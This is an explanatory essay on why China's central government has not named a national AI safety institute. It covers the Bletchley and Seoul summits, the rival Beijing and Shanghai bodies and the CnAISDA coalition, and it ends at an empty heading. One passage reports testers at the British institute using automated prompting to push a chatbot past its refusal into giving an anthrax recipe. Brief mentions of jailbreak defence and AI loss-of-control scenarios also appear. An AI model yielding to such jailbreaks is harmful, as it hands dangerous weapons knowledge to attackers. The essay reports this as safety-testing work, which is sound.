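# Why China has not designated a national AI safety institute

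## What an AI safety institute is and what China lacked

An AI safety institute (AISI) is a government-backed technical body that studies, tests or sets guidance on the risks of advanced artificial intelligence. The United Kingdom and the United States announced the first two in November 2023, during Britain's AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. A year later, nine countries and the European Union formed an international network of such bodies. China, which leads the world in building advanced AI alongside the United States, was not a member, and its central government had not named an institute. In February 2025 a coalition of Chinese research institutions, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), presented itself as the Chinese counterpart. Its official standing is still unclear, and so are the Chinese government's reasons for not naming a national body.

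### What the institutes do

Governments set up the first institutes because they were worried about frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Before the Bletchley summit, companies that built such models normally only briefed officials on the risks. At Bletchley, as Mohanty and Bharadwaj recount in *The Importance of AI Safety Institutes* (2024), the companies present agreed to independent testing of their latest models. Governments then needed people who could do the testing. Britain already had a taskforce on frontier models, set up in April 2023, and turned it into its institute.

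*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) describes the British, American and Japanese institutes as technical government bodies with a mandate for the safety of advanced AI and no regulatory powers. It sorts their work into research, standards and cooperation, with evaluations central to all three. An evaluation tests an AI system on a set of tasks to find out what it can do and how it behaves. The British institute's early evaluations tested whether a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack, provide expert knowledge of chemistry and biology that could be used for harm, or take sequences of actions on its own that people might struggle to control. They also tested how easily users could get round the model's safeguards.

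*مختبر بريطاني متطور يرصد المخاطر الكامنة في الذكاء الاصطناعي*, the Arabic version of a 2026 New York Times report by Satariano and Mozur, describes one such test in London. Four specialists tried to get a chatbot to explain how to make an anthrax weapon. When it refused, they used an algorithm to send it thousands of prompts, and it eventually produced a list of materials and a recipe. The institute passes findings like this to the developer, which tries to fix the fault.

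Besides testing models, the British institute has released its evaluation software, Inspect, for others to use, and it researches "safety cases", which are structured arguments that an AI system is safe in a particular setting. On standards, the institutes mostly write guidance. In July 2024, the American institute published draft guidance on how developers should manage the risk that people misuse their models, covering threat profiles, risk thresholds and protection against model theft.

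Cooperation ranges from agreements between two institutes on sharing test methods to meetings at which scientists try to agree on what the risks are. It is a large part of some institutes' work. Japan's institute has announced that it will do no research and development of its own, and Araujo and colleagues expect it to draw on evaluations from partners abroad. A government may therefore want an institute mainly to gain access to other governments' institutes, a motive that comes up repeatedly in the Chinese case.

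Araujo and colleagues report complaints that the institutes specialise too narrowly, duplicate existing organisations such as standards bodies, and may lose their impartiality by being close to AI companies. The complaint about duplication has some force in China, which already has several state-backed bodies that test models and write standards.

### New units, a regulator and coalitions

The UK and the US built new units inside government. The British institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and Satariano and Mozur report that it has about 100 staff and £360 million in public funding. The American one is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a measurement and standards agency in the Commerce Department. It started with $10 million and around a dozen staff, and Satariano and Mozur put its 2026 funding at about the same amount.

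The British body was renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The American body became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and was renamed again in October 2026, this time with "Super Intelligence" in its name. The American changes came under a president who had opposed government intervention in AI development, but the body's work continued. Expansión's *Trump impone el "filtro" del gobierno* (2026) reported in May 2026 that the US government would evaluate new models before their release. This seems to have been a response to Mythos, a model that the American company Anthropic had kept from the public because it was so good at finding weaknesses in computer security.

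In the European Union, a regulator called the EU AI Office serves as the AI safety institute. It enforces the AI Act, the Union's law on AI, and so has legal powers that the British institute lacks. It also has a unit for AI safety and evaluates general-purpose models. Elmgren and Guest observe in *Where's China's AI Safety Institute?* that the office does almost no research, unlike every other AISI, but has filled the role in practice by representing the EU at meetings of the institutes.

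Singapore designated an existing organization, the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University, as its AI safety institute. China also had the option of designating an existing organization.

Canada, France and India spread the task over several existing organisations. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) groups CnAISDA with these coalitions. It adds that France and India did not discuss the possibility that advanced AI might be hard to keep under control when they announced their institutes in January 2025, whereas CnAISDA returned to the catastrophic risks that had motivated the earliest institutes. Neither its coalition structure nor its choice of subject disqualifies CnAISDA as a safety institute, but its relationship with the state leaves its status in doubt.

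### Three tests of designation

AI safety institutes vary so much in form that a body's form cannot show whether a country has one. A better guide is designation, which means that a central government publicly names one body as its national AI safety institute. Three tests make the term precise enough to apply to particular cases.

Designating a national institute requires a public act of the central government. In 2026, for example, Germany's National Security Council decided to set up an institute that would analyse AI models and exchange information with institutes abroad, and a government spokesman announced the decision, as Diena.lt's *Vokietija steigs dirbtinio intelekto saugos tarnybą* reported. The Chinese equivalent would be a document or announcement from the State Council, China's cabinet, or from a ministry or commission with national authority. A city government opening its own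 institute does not qualify, nor does an organisation describing itself as the national one.

This test is less reliable in China, where the leadership does not announce every mandate it gives. According to Sheehan in *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, top leaders apparently assigned the economic planning commission to coordinate AI policy across the ministries after ChatGPT arrived, but never made this public. An unannounced AISI is therefore possible, but it would be odd, because much of an institute's usefulness comes from foreign governments knowing whom to contact.

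The body also needs its own staff and money. Without them, it may do little more than put a common name on work its members would have done anyway. Araujo and colleagues raised this doubt in 2024 about a "Chinese AI Safety Network" of existing organisations. A body can meet this test only partly and still count as an institute. Coalitions borrow staff from their members, and Araujo and colleagues listed the funding of the Japanese and French bodies as unclear that year, although the Japanese government had plainly established an institute.

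Finally, the body needs authority to speak for the state. Without it, Elmgren and Guest write, foreign institutes have to work out for themselves which Chinese organisations have influence, and they may spread their time over several that have little. Someone also has to align domestic interests behind an international position, and a single body with an official mandate does this best. A central hub would presumably also have a routine way to take questions to senior Party officials, so decisions would come faster.

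Shanghai AI Lab, a state-backed laboratory, has researchers and resources and evaluates models for severe risks, but the central government has not publicly named it as the national AI safety institute.

### The Chinese ministries and research bodies

Several ministries and commissions share authority over AI in China, and some of them oversee research, testing or standards bodies. Sheehan mapped these organizations after the summit between Presidents Trump and Xi in May 2026, and warned that outsiders find their turf wars very hard to understand. The best guide to the research and standards bodies is *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts*, a survey by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. It looked for government-linked Chinese institutions doing work similar to that of the British and American institutes.

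| Body | What it is | Part in AI policy |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) | Internet and data regulator | Writes and enforces most binding AI rules |
| National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) | Economic planning commission | Coordinates AI policy across ministries and leads the plan for spreading AI through the economy |
| Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) | Science ministry | Advises the leadership on the direction of science and funds major projects |
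| Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) | Industry ministry | Leads on industrial uses of AI and does much of the technical work behind the CAC's rules |
| Ministry of Foreign Affairs (MFA) | Foreign ministry | Leads AI diplomacy |
| TC260 | National standards committee for cybersecurity | Writes AI safety standards and risk frameworks |
| China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) | Think tank and testing body under MIIT | Evaluates models and leads an alliance of AI companies |
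| Shanghai AI Lab | State-backed research laboratory | Supports the AI industry and evaluates models for severe risks |
| Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) | State-backed research institute | Develops advanced AI and brings Chinese and foreign scientists together |
| Institute for AI International Governance (I-AIIG) | Policy institute at Tsinghua University | Studies AI governance and hosts international meetings |
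| Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance (Beijing-AISI) | Municipal body led by the scientist Zeng Yi | Works as an AISI for the city of Beijing |

The lines of control overlap. TC260 is formally a committee of the national standards body, but Sheehan counts it among the organisations under the CAC. The CAC also serves as the office of a Communist Party commission on cyberspace, and since 2023 MOST has had the same role for a Party commission on science and technology. According to Sheehan, political power lies with the Party side of these arrangements.

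The CAC already requires AI models to be registered and tested before release, so in one sense the Chinese state examined AI models before most Western governments did. For most of the past five years, however, the CAC concentrated on "content security", or keeping AI output within the Party's limits on online speech. Prothom Alo's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* traces how the CAC's interests have since widened, using two documents published under its guidance. A safety framework of September 2024 contained the first explicit scenario of future AI escaping human control, and an expanded version a year later added a principle of preventing this.

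### The double meaning of *anquan*

Chinese uses the same word, *anquan* (安全), for both safety and security work. The word also appears in the Chinese terms for national security and cybersecurity. English-speaking governments can signal a change of emphasis by switching from "safety" to "security", as Britain did when it renamed its institute, but the name can stay the same in Chinese.

The ambiguity makes official Chinese statements hard for outsiders to interpret. In July 2024 the Third Plenum, a Party meeting that sets economic and social policy for years ahead, called for a system of AI *anquan* supervision. Some observers took this as a hint that China would set up a national AISI. But Singer and colleagues note that the document did not specify which risks the system should address. The official explanation mentioned employment, privacy and "the norms of international relations". A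 commitment to *anquan* can cover testing whether AI models help with biological weapons or whether they give politically unwelcome answers.

The word also appeared in Chinese policy before the institutes existed. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) notes that CAICT published a framework for AI *anquan* in 2018, before today's international AI safety community had taken shape. The word is also politically loaded, because the balance between *anquan* and development is one of Xi Jinping's central themes. DigiChina therefore finds it unsurprising that CnAISDA has both goals in its name. Safety comes before development in the English name but after it in the Chinese one.

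### The date of the claim, and six explanations

Elmgren and Guest wrote in November 2024, in the week of the network's first meeting, that China "has not designated an official, national-level AISI". CnAISDA appeared three months later, and writers have since disagreed about whether it counts as one. IAPS called it China's "official AISI counterpart" in a note added to its survey in August 2025, and Satariano and Mozur list China among the countries that have created institutes similar to Britain's. Sheehan, writing in 2026, describes CnAISDA as a first attempt that is not really equivalent to the British or American body in design or mandate.

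Some of this disagreement is over whether the question is if China has an organisation that foreign institutes can treat as a counterpart, or if its central government has publicly named a national institute. No formal designation by the central government was known as of September 2026.

Six explanations for the absence recur, and they do not exclude one another:

1. Chinese cities, institutions and parts of the bureaucracy competed over who would control a national institute, as Elmgren and Guest reported in 2024, and this held up a decision.
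2. A government that wants to lead in AI governance was reluctant to copy a model that the United States and the United Kingdom had invented.
3. Chinese leaders feared the embarrassment of founding an institute in order to join the network and then being refused entry.
4. The Chinese government prefers to deal with AI governance at the United Nations, which Singer and colleagues describe as its traditional choice of forum.
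5. Chinese leaders put economic development first, and safety at the frontier comes second to it, as AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* argues.
6. Bodies such as CAICT, Shanghai AI Lab and TC260 already do much of what an AISI does, which leaves less need for a new one.

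## China at the Bletchley and Seoul summits, 2023 and 2024

Three of the possible explanations, reluctance to copy the West, fear of a refusal and a preference for the United Nations, depend on how China treats forums led by Western governments. The earliest evidence of this comes from the first two AI safety summits, at Bletchley Park in 2023 and in Seoul in May 2024. At Seoul, which Britain co-hosted with South Korea, a group of governments agreed to link their safety institutes in a network. Chinese officials attended both summits, but China signed only the first of the joint texts that governments agreed there.

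### The dispute over inviting China

Britain wanted China at Bletchley, against the wishes of some of its allies. Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, cited a report in Japan's Nikkei that the Japanese government had told Britain it would not support an invitation. Elmgren and Guest write that some American officials also reportedly opposed inviting China.

Some of the objections to China's attendance were practical. Before the Bletchley summit, GovAI, an AI governance research centre, warned in *What Should the Global Summit on AI Safety Try to Accomplish?* that a Chinese presence might put off other participants, cause more disagreement and keep people from speaking freely on some subjects. It added that smaller side meetings would partly solve the problem. Britain did something similar on the summit's second day.

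Within Britain, the objections to China's invitation were political. Liz Truss, a former prime minister, wrote to her successor, Rishi Sunak, asking him to withdraw it. HuffPost UK's *Liz Truss Savages Rishi Sunak For Inviting China To Artificial Intelligence Summit* quotes her argument that "no reasonable person expects China to abide by anything agreed" there. Sunak kept the invitation open, arguing that a serious AI strategy had to at least try to engage all the leading AI powers.

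The United States gave China a reason to stay away from the Bletchley summit when it tightened its controls on exports of advanced AI chips to China on 17 October 2023, two weeks beforehand. Chatham House's *Balancing China's role in the UK's AI agenda* (2023) noted on 30 October that China had accepted the invitation but seemed to be leaving itself room to withdraw at the last minute. China still attended, which suggests that its government put some value on being there.

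### Bletchley

Wu Zhaohui, a vice minister of science and technology, led the Chinese delegation and spoke at the opening session alongside the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo. According to Reuters, he argued that small countries have the same right as large ones to develop and use AI. He also called for AI technology to be made public on open-source terms. In Henshall's *Why China's Involvement in the U.K. AI Safety Summit Was So Significant* (2023), the analyst Bill Drexel interprets the remark about rights as an allusion to the American chip controls and notes that China benefits from the open release of models.

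The Chinese delegation used the Bletchley summit to promote the Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi Jinping had launched two weeks earlier. According to Xinhua's *China calls for AI safety cooperation at summit*, the delegation asked for more representation of developing countries and an international mechanism "with universal participation". Xinhua is China's state news agency, so this is the official account of China's aims.

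On the first day of the Bletchley summit, China, the United States, 26 other countries and the European Union agreed a declaration, which the British government published as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). They recognised that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether by misuse or by accident, and resolved to support "an internationally inclusive network of scientific research on frontier AI safety". The declaration allowed approaches to differ with national circumstances and created no organisation, so China could sign it without changing anything at home.

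The second day produced a narrower agreement. Sunak chaired a meeting of AI companies and what Britain called "like-minded" governments. Ten countries and the EU, but not China, agreed to work together on testing the next generation of models before and after release, according to the chair's statement from that session, *Safety Testing* (UK government, 2023). Britain launched its AI Safety Institute as its contribution to this work.

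The Chinese science ministry said a day later that Wu had attended a ministerial meeting on the second day, although he did not appear in the official handshakes or the group photograph. The ministry declined to tell Reuters why China had not agreed to the testing proposal, and it referred a question about Wu's absence from the public events to the British government (*China Took Part in Leaders' AI Meeting Even Though UK Did Not*, 2023).

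It isn't clear that anyone offered China the testing agreement. Oliver Dowden, Britain's deputy prime minister, had said the day before that it "might not be appropriate for China to join" some of the sessions. *The AI Seoul Summit*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, implies that the organisers of both summits invited China only to the ministers' meeting, not the leaders' session. If so, China's absence from the first agreement on government testing was at least partly a British decision.

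### Seoul

At the Seoul summit, leaders met online on 21 May 2024 and agreed a declaration. Its annex, the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), launched the network of institutes. The EU and ten countries agreed to the annex, and the same ten countries had agreed to the testing statement on the second day at Bletchley.

If CSIS is right that the organisers invited China only to the ministers' meeting on 22 May, China was not in the session that agreed this statement. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada also reports that no Chinese official attended or signed at the leaders' level. Elmgren and Guest describe the statement as one for the countries in attendance and write that Chinese representatives attended Seoul but did not sign it, which gives the impression that China refused.

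The following day, ministers from 27 countries and a representative of the EU agreed to the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024) and The Independent both reported that China took part in the ministerial meetings but not in the agreement. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada reported instead that Chinese representatives signed a ministerial statement, but China is not on the official list of countries.

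English-language accounts of the summit cite no official Chinese reason, although one may exist in Chinese. Brookings' *The Bletchley Park process could be a building block for global cooperation* calls the reason "not entirely clear" and suggests that China was reluctant to join arrangements it sees as promoting a Western-centric view of AI governance. That explanation is plausible for the leaders' texts but fits the ministerial statement less well. India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and Saudi Arabia all signed the ministerial statement, which has long passages on developing countries, whose representation China had pressed for at Bletchley. Of the 28 countries in the Bletchley Declaration, only Brazil, China and Ireland are missing from the ministerial statement.

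The section on safety may have been the obstacle. The ministers recognised a growing role for governments in promoting "credible external evaluations" of frontier models developed in their countries, where those models could pose severe risks. They planned to share evaluation datasets and to identify the thresholds at which risks become severe, with proposals to follow before the next summit. These plans would have little effect on Rwanda or Chile, which do not build frontier models, but they would affect Chinese developers directly. No Chinese official is known to have given this reason, so it is a guess based on the text. The lack of a Chinese safety institute probably did not stop China, because the ministers proposed to cooperate through safety institutes "or other relevant institutions", and China had several of those.

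One Chinese company, Zhipu AI, joined 15 other firms at Seoul in signing the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a voluntary promise to publish how they measure risk, to set thresholds for intolerable risk and not to deploy models that exceed them. Brookings believes that Beijing approved this, probably to test what would happen if leading Chinese firms joined such schemes while the government stayed out, but it offers no direct evidence of the approval. If this reading is correct, the Chinese government took part in the safety process at Seoul through Zhipu without committing itself to anything.

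### From an "inclusive" network to "key partners"

| Text | Who agreed it | Main plan for cooperation | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 1 November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | An "internationally inclusive network" of research on frontier AI safety | Signed |
| Bletchley testing statement, 2 November 2023 | Ten countries and the EU, with AI companies | Joint work on testing models before and after release | Not listed |
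| Seoul Statement of Intent, 21 May 2024 | The same ten countries and the EU | An "international network among key partners" | Not listed, and apparently not invited to the session |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, 22 May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | Thresholds for severe risk, shared evaluation datasets and testing guidelines | Attended, did not sign |

The Bletchley Declaration and the Seoul Statement of Intent both promise an international network for the science of AI safety. The Bletchley network would include existing and new scientific collaborations of every kind, and the declaration promises to broaden cooperation to further countries. The Seoul network, by contrast, would be built from government-backed institutions, and the statement refers to "key partners" without defining them. The UK government's press release described the institutions as publicly backed bodies "similar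 to the UK's AI Safety Institute". A Chinese leader who disliked the idea of copying a British invention would have read that phrase as confirmation that a safety institute was one.

The cooperation also became more demanding. The Bletchley signatories had accepted that national approaches might differ, but the Seoul group wanted to align policies where appropriate and make their technical methods work together. Their list of possible steps included sharing information on what models can do, building evaluations jointly, and "appropriate research security practices", a term that usually covers protecting research from theft and foreign interference. Britain and the United States saw China as a leading source of those threats. Chatham House notes that in 2022 the head of the FBI called China the "biggest long-term threat to our economic and national security". Both governments would have found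 it awkward to share details of frontier models with a Chinese institute, whatever China signed.

The narrower group already existed on the second day of the Bletchley summit, when its members spoke of working with governments that had "aligned interests and relevant capabilities". The Seoul Statement of Intent refers explicitly to that session. China was included from the beginning in the broad diplomatic track, but not in the smaller track on testing, which the institutes' network grew out of. This gives some support to the view that Chinese leaders feared a refusal, since they had seen a group form without them twice in seven months. The group was not closed to all other countries, though. Kenya had not agreed to the Seoul statement, but Elmgren and Guest note that it was invited to the network's first meeting.

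### Does China prefer a seat at Western-led meetings?

Elmgren and Guest conclude from China's attendance at both summits that it clearly prefers to keep "a seat at the table" when Western governments convene minilateral forums, which are meetings of a limited, selected group of states. They give this conduct more weight than China's frequent calls for the UN to be the main platform for governing AI.

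China's attendance at both summits suggests that it considered these forums legitimate, since it had plenty of excuses to stay away. It sent Vice Minister Wu to Bletchley two weeks after new American chip controls and during a public argument over whether China should be there. When Britain left Wu out of its account of the second day, his ministry made a point of telling the press that he had been present. China also attended the ministers' meeting at Seoul, even though the leaders had met without it the day before.

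China could go to Bletchley without giving up anything at the UN, so its attendance does not show which forum it preferred. Wu used the selective summit to argue for a mechanism with global participation. China's attendance is consistent with a real preference for the UN combined with a wish not to miss what other governments were deciding. It is also consistent with a less generous possibility that Drexel offered Henshall, that taking part in safety discussions gives China more time to work on its own AI development.

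China's signatures suggest a more limited preference than the one Elmgren and Guest describe. China signed the broadest text, which required nothing specific, but not the ministerial statement, which included concrete plans for testing. In September 2024, at another summit in Seoul, this one on military AI and attended by nearly 100 countries, China also declined to sign a declaration that humans should make the key decisions on using nuclear weapons, according to Fortune's *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons* (2024). That declaration was not binding either, so legal obligation can't have deterred China from signing.

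Attending a summit is also much less demanding than running a national institute. One ministry can handle a summit, which takes a delegation, a speech and a few days. An institute is a standing commitment, and it has to answer foreign requests for information between summits, without a public audience. A government could easily want to attend summits but hesitate to create an institute. China's attendance is therefore evidence against the idea that it shuns Western-led forums altogether, but only weak evidence that it wanted to join the institutes' network.

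French officials had told CSIS that safety would be only one of five topics at the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. Participants adopted a final statement, but the United States and Britain declined to sign it, Lokmat Times reported. Those two governments had founded the first safety institutes, so even a Chinese signature on the statement would be weak evidence about the network.

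## Competing bids from Beijing and Shanghai in 2024

When governments meeting in Seoul agreed in May 2024 to link their AI safety institutes, China showed little outward sign of setting up its own. Over the next six months, leading Chinese scientists asked for a national institute, the Communist Party's leadership called for oversight of AI, and two city governments opened bodies that looked like candidates for the role. The central government designated none of them. Elmgren and Guest attribute this partly to a contest over who would be in charge, and the events of that year are the main evidence for their view.

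### Scientists ask for an institute

The idea was first discussed publicly in June 2024, at the annual conference of BAAI, the state-backed research institute in Beijing. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* (2024), the full version of Elmgren and Guest's survey for IAPS, describes the event as arguably the most prestigious AI conference in China. On one panel, Chinese and Western speakers discussed AI safety. According to Singer and colleagues, several of the Chinese panellists responded to comments by Max Tegmark, a US-based AI researcher, by saying they were keen on a Chinese institute.

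The same month, Zeng Yi, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, announced the "Chinese AI Safety Network" on X and called it "complementary" to the foreign institutes. The network's home page linked only to its members' existing work and had no Chinese version, which is odd for a body meant to organise research in China. Zeng seems to have made it mostly for foreign readers.

The call in July came from two people with more influence in China. Elmgren and Guest report that Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin told a conference that China should set up its own institute so that it could join the growing network and take part in discussions other governments had already started. Yao is the only person in China to have won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, and Xi Jinping has written him a public letter of praise. Zhang is a former president of the internet company Baidu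 and runs an AI institute at Tsinghua University.

They probably said this at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in early July. Concordia AI (2024), a Beijing-based AI safety organisation, lists Zhang among the speakers at a forum it hosted there on 5 July. Yao had spoken at another forum the day before. I-AIIG's *World Artificial Intelligence Conference 2024 • Forum on Frontier Artificial Intelligence Technologies* (2024) reports that he urged China to build an AI governance framework suited to its circumstances, but it mentions no call for an institute. Elmgren and Guest's account is therefore the only evidence that he publicly asked for one that month.

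Yao and Zhang raised the subject again in September, in more general terms, when they and three foreign scientists convened a meeting in Venice. The participants issued a statement asking states to develop domestic authorities that could detect and respond to catastrophic risks from AI. The signatories included people from BAAI, Shanghai AI Lab and Singapore's safety institute. By then a group of well-connected Chinese scientists favoured something like an institute, but none of them could create a national one.

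### What the Third Plenum committed the Party to

The Party's Central Committee held its Third Plenum on 15–18 July. The official English version of its decision called for "instituting oversight systems to ensure the safety of AI". Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* (2025) notes that the translators chose "safety", although some earlier documents had used "security". The decision put AI in the same category as cybersecurity, biological security and natural disasters. A study guide for Party members warned against sacrificing safety for development. Singer and colleagues consider this the Party's most authoritative endorsement of AI safety up to that point.

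The plenum's decision commits the Party to "oversight systems", and Concordia AI was certain that the government would carry out this provision, given the authority behind it. But the provision does not require an institute, and oversight in the usual sense is closer to what the CAC, the internet regulator, already does than to the work of the British and American institutes. The Party could keep its promise by strengthening the CAC, passing a law or writing better standards, without creating a new national body.

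Official comments after the plenum gave supporters of an institute little encouragement. On 12 August the director of the CAC, Zhuang Rongwen, discussed the decision in an interview with Xinhua. According to the summary in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #17*, he promised standards for safety testing and emergency response, and measures against leaks of personal information, fabricated information and intellectual property violations. The summary mentions no institute. A senior official from Jiangsu province interpreted the provision more broadly in the *People's Daily*, the Party's newspaper, and called for research on "frontier safety technology" and on keeping general-purpose models under control. Such research is much closer to what a safety institute does, but a provincial official cannot commit the central government to creating one.

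In January 2025, Concordia AI still listed as an open question whether the provision would change any institutions. The steps it could cite were in standards, where TC260, the cybersecurity standards committee, had just published a draft list of standards it might write, including some on loss of control and the use of AI in cyberattacks. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* describes a later revision of the Cybersecurity Law, which added an article on AI that promises better risk monitoring and safety oversight. The government could take both steps without designating an institute.

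### Two cities open their own bodies

Shanghai moved first. At the closing ceremony of the World AI Conference in early July, the city's information security testing centre and a research centre within Shanghai AI Lab launched the Shanghai AI Safety and Governance Laboratory. The city's economy and information technology department and its internet regulator supported it. The laboratory was to research safety standards, develop technical tools for governance and help the AI industry grow. The launch came before the plenum, so it can't have been a response to the plenum's published decision, although Shanghai officials may have known what was coming. Half a year later, Concordia AI had seen no news of any activity by the laboratory.

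The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, or Beijing-AISI, opened on 3 September. The city's bureau of economy and information technology supervises it, according to Liu Chao Lab, a research group at Beijing Normal University. Zeng Yi became its head, with Wei Kai as his deputy. Wei ran the AI research institute at CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank, which linked the city body to a national ministry from the start. A slide at the opening ceremony also listed Yang Yaodong, a Peking University specialist in making AI systems follow human values, among the institute's "core research forces".

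Beijing-AISI did more than its Shanghai counterpart to look like a national institute. It began work on a system for assessing the ethics and safety of AI and on what it called a "Safe AI Foundation Model". Within a month of opening, it published a paper with the Chinese Academy of Sciences and another centre on protecting language models against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safeguards. Singer and colleagues later wrote that Beijing-AISI appeared to carry out safety evaluations of Chinese models. Its English name added to the resemblance. The Chinese name translates more directly as "laboratory", but the English one uses "institute", and the abbreviation on its website is the acronym that foreign governments use for their own bodies.

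Zeng also had personal standing. He had attended the Bletchley summit, briefed the UN Security Council on AI and served on the UN's AI advisory body. He also sits on a Chinese national committee on AI governance, according to SCAI's *Yi Zeng* (2025), a profile for a Singapore government conference. Foreign officials looking for a contact on AI safety in China would have found him quickly.

In October 2024 Beijing-AISI hosted the British AI Safety Institute for a meeting. Elmgren and Guest cite the meeting and the abbreviated name to argue that the city bodies were openly seeking promotion to the national level. They don't give an agenda or an outcome. The British foreign secretary, David Lammy, was in Beijing on 18 October. Singer (2024), in *How the UK Should Engage China at AI's Frontier*, urged him to discuss AI safety on the visit, but nothing published connects the visit with the institutes'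 meeting.

The meeting was still useful to Beijing-AISI because it let a city body only weeks old show that it was dealing directly with one of the two original institutes. But the British could meet a municipal institute without treating it as China's representative.

### A network on a slide at the United Nations

In September, the month his institute, Beijing-AISI, opened, Zeng gave a speech at the United Nations with a slide that mentioned a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network". Singer and colleagues, the only source for the slide, write that he presented this network as roughly analogous to a safety institute. That would be a strange move if he had simply wanted the national title for Beijing-AISI.

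A website with a matching Chinese name appeared at about the same time. DigiChina found that the site named no people or organisations and that the Internet Archive first captured it in September 2024. It was one of several sites that autumn claiming to represent a Chinese institute. The name on Zeng's slide is also a literal translation of the Chinese name CnAISDA used when it appeared five months later.

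Zeng, the head of one supposed contender, was therefore already publicly supporting a network as a shared solution, under what became its final name, when the contest between the cities had barely begun. It isn't known whether he had official approval to mention it. He may have been announcing a plan that the government had accepted in principle, or promoting one that he hoped it would accept. China Daily's *Zeng Yi* (2024) reports that on the day Beijing-AISI opened, he had also told a seminar in Beijing that AI safety governance was not a matter of countries competing for international influence, but he was talking about rivalry between states, not between Chinese cities.

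Rumours of a national institute had circulated since the summer, and people in the field seemed to be debating its form, leader and members. In late October and early November, several Chinese and foreign experts in Beijing noted that the government had still not announced anything. Singer and colleagues describe several later signs that an official institute was coming, "perhaps imminently", but the year ended without one.

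### How rivalry could hold up a designation

Becoming the national institute would have brought an organisation regular contact with foreign governments, probably money and staff, and a better chance of being heard by the leadership. Many organisations had a plausible claim, and each therefore had a reason to resist the appointment of another. When Elmgren and Guest speculated about who might run a Chinese institute, they named seven people from six organisations: Tsinghua, Peking University, the Chinese Academy of Sciences, BAAI, Shanghai AI Lab and Peng Cheng Lab, whose military links would have made it an awkward partner for foreigners. Choosing any one of them would have meant turning down five others with influential leaders.

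The choice would also have affected the ministries that share authority over AI, because some candidates already had ties to one of them. CAICT is part of the industry ministry, while BAAI gets its funding from the science ministry and the city of Beijing. Naming CAICT as the national institute would have given the industry ministry the lead on a subject that the CAC regarded as its own. No ministry could have settled this alone, so the decision presumably had to go to more senior leaders, who had many other things to deal with.

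By late 2024 the existing institutes differed so much that China had, in Elmgren and Guest's words, "no definite playbook" to follow. A standard design might have limited the argument. An institute that mainly tested models would have suited CAICT or Shanghai AI Lab, which already did this work, while one that mainly talked to foreigners would have suited Tsinghua, which had long experience of international meetings. Disagreements about the institute's purpose were therefore also disagreements about who should get it. Elmgren and Guest suspect that similar manoeuvring may have gone on inside the government and the Party over the institute's location, staff and goals.

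The outcome fits this account reasonably well. CnAISDA was formed as a coalition, so the government did not have to choose a winner. DigiChina notes that the coalition's list of members included neither Beijing-AISI nor the Shanghai laboratory. Both bids failed, but the people behind them were still represented through Shanghai AI Lab and Zeng's institute at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, which were both members.

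### Was the rivalry a cause or a symptom?

No Chinese official is known to have described a dispute over the institute. The evidence for one is overlapping launches, names and websites that implied national ambitions, and what people told foreign researchers in interviews. Most of it comes from Elmgren and Guest, who wrote the IAPS survey and the November 2024 article together, and the 2025 paper with Singer. The 2025 paper adds evidence from dozens of interviews, but the three publications are not independent of one another. They are also cautiously worded. The survey, for example, says only that the new bodies "may be positioning themselves" for national recognition. DigiChina lists bureaucratic friction as one of several private guesses by observers, and concludes that the "back story remains unclear".

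City officials could have wanted the Beijing institute and the Shanghai laboratory for ordinary local reasons, even if nobody was thinking about a national designation. Beijing's July 2024 plan for spreading AI through its economy included one paragraph calling for safety testing standards and a system to warn of risks, and an institute to work on them was an obvious next step. One of the Shanghai laboratory's aims was to help the industry grow.

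The two camps also overlapped. Yao was a dean at Tsinghua in Beijing and dean of the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute. Wei Kai worked for a national ministry's think tank while serving as deputy head of a Beijing city body. These ties make a direct contest between Beijing and Shanghai less likely than a looser competition among institutions and their patrons, although people with several posts can still have a favourite.

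The leadership may also not have decided whether it wanted an institute. The people who publicly asked for one in the summer of 2024 were scientists. No minister or senior Party leader is known to have joined them, and neither the plenum's decision nor the reported remarks of the CAC's director mention such an institute. Singer and colleagues describe the whole effort as the work of "policy entrepreneurs", well-connected experts who promote an idea until the government takes it up. If that is right, the launches and websites were meant to persuade an undecided leadership as much as to beat rival organisations. The organisations would then have been competing because nobody had said who would fill the role, or whether anyone would.

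The reports that an official institute was close count against this reading, because they suggest that someone in government was backing the idea by late 2024. But Singer and colleagues do not say what the indications were, and one ministry can support a plan that the leadership has not agreed to. Both explanations can also be true. A quarrel over who should run the institute would easily have put off leaders who had no strong wish for one, although leaders who badly wanted it could have ended the quarrel by giving an order.

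Rivalry is a more convincing explanation for the form China chose than for the time it took. CnAISDA launched only eight months after the BAAI panel, which is not long for a government to set up a new kind of body, even without a dispute. No formal designation followed in the 19 months to September 2026, and rivalry is a weaker explanation for that longer delay because almost all the evidence of open bids for the title comes from 2024.

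## The San Francisco meeting of 2024 and the network's membership

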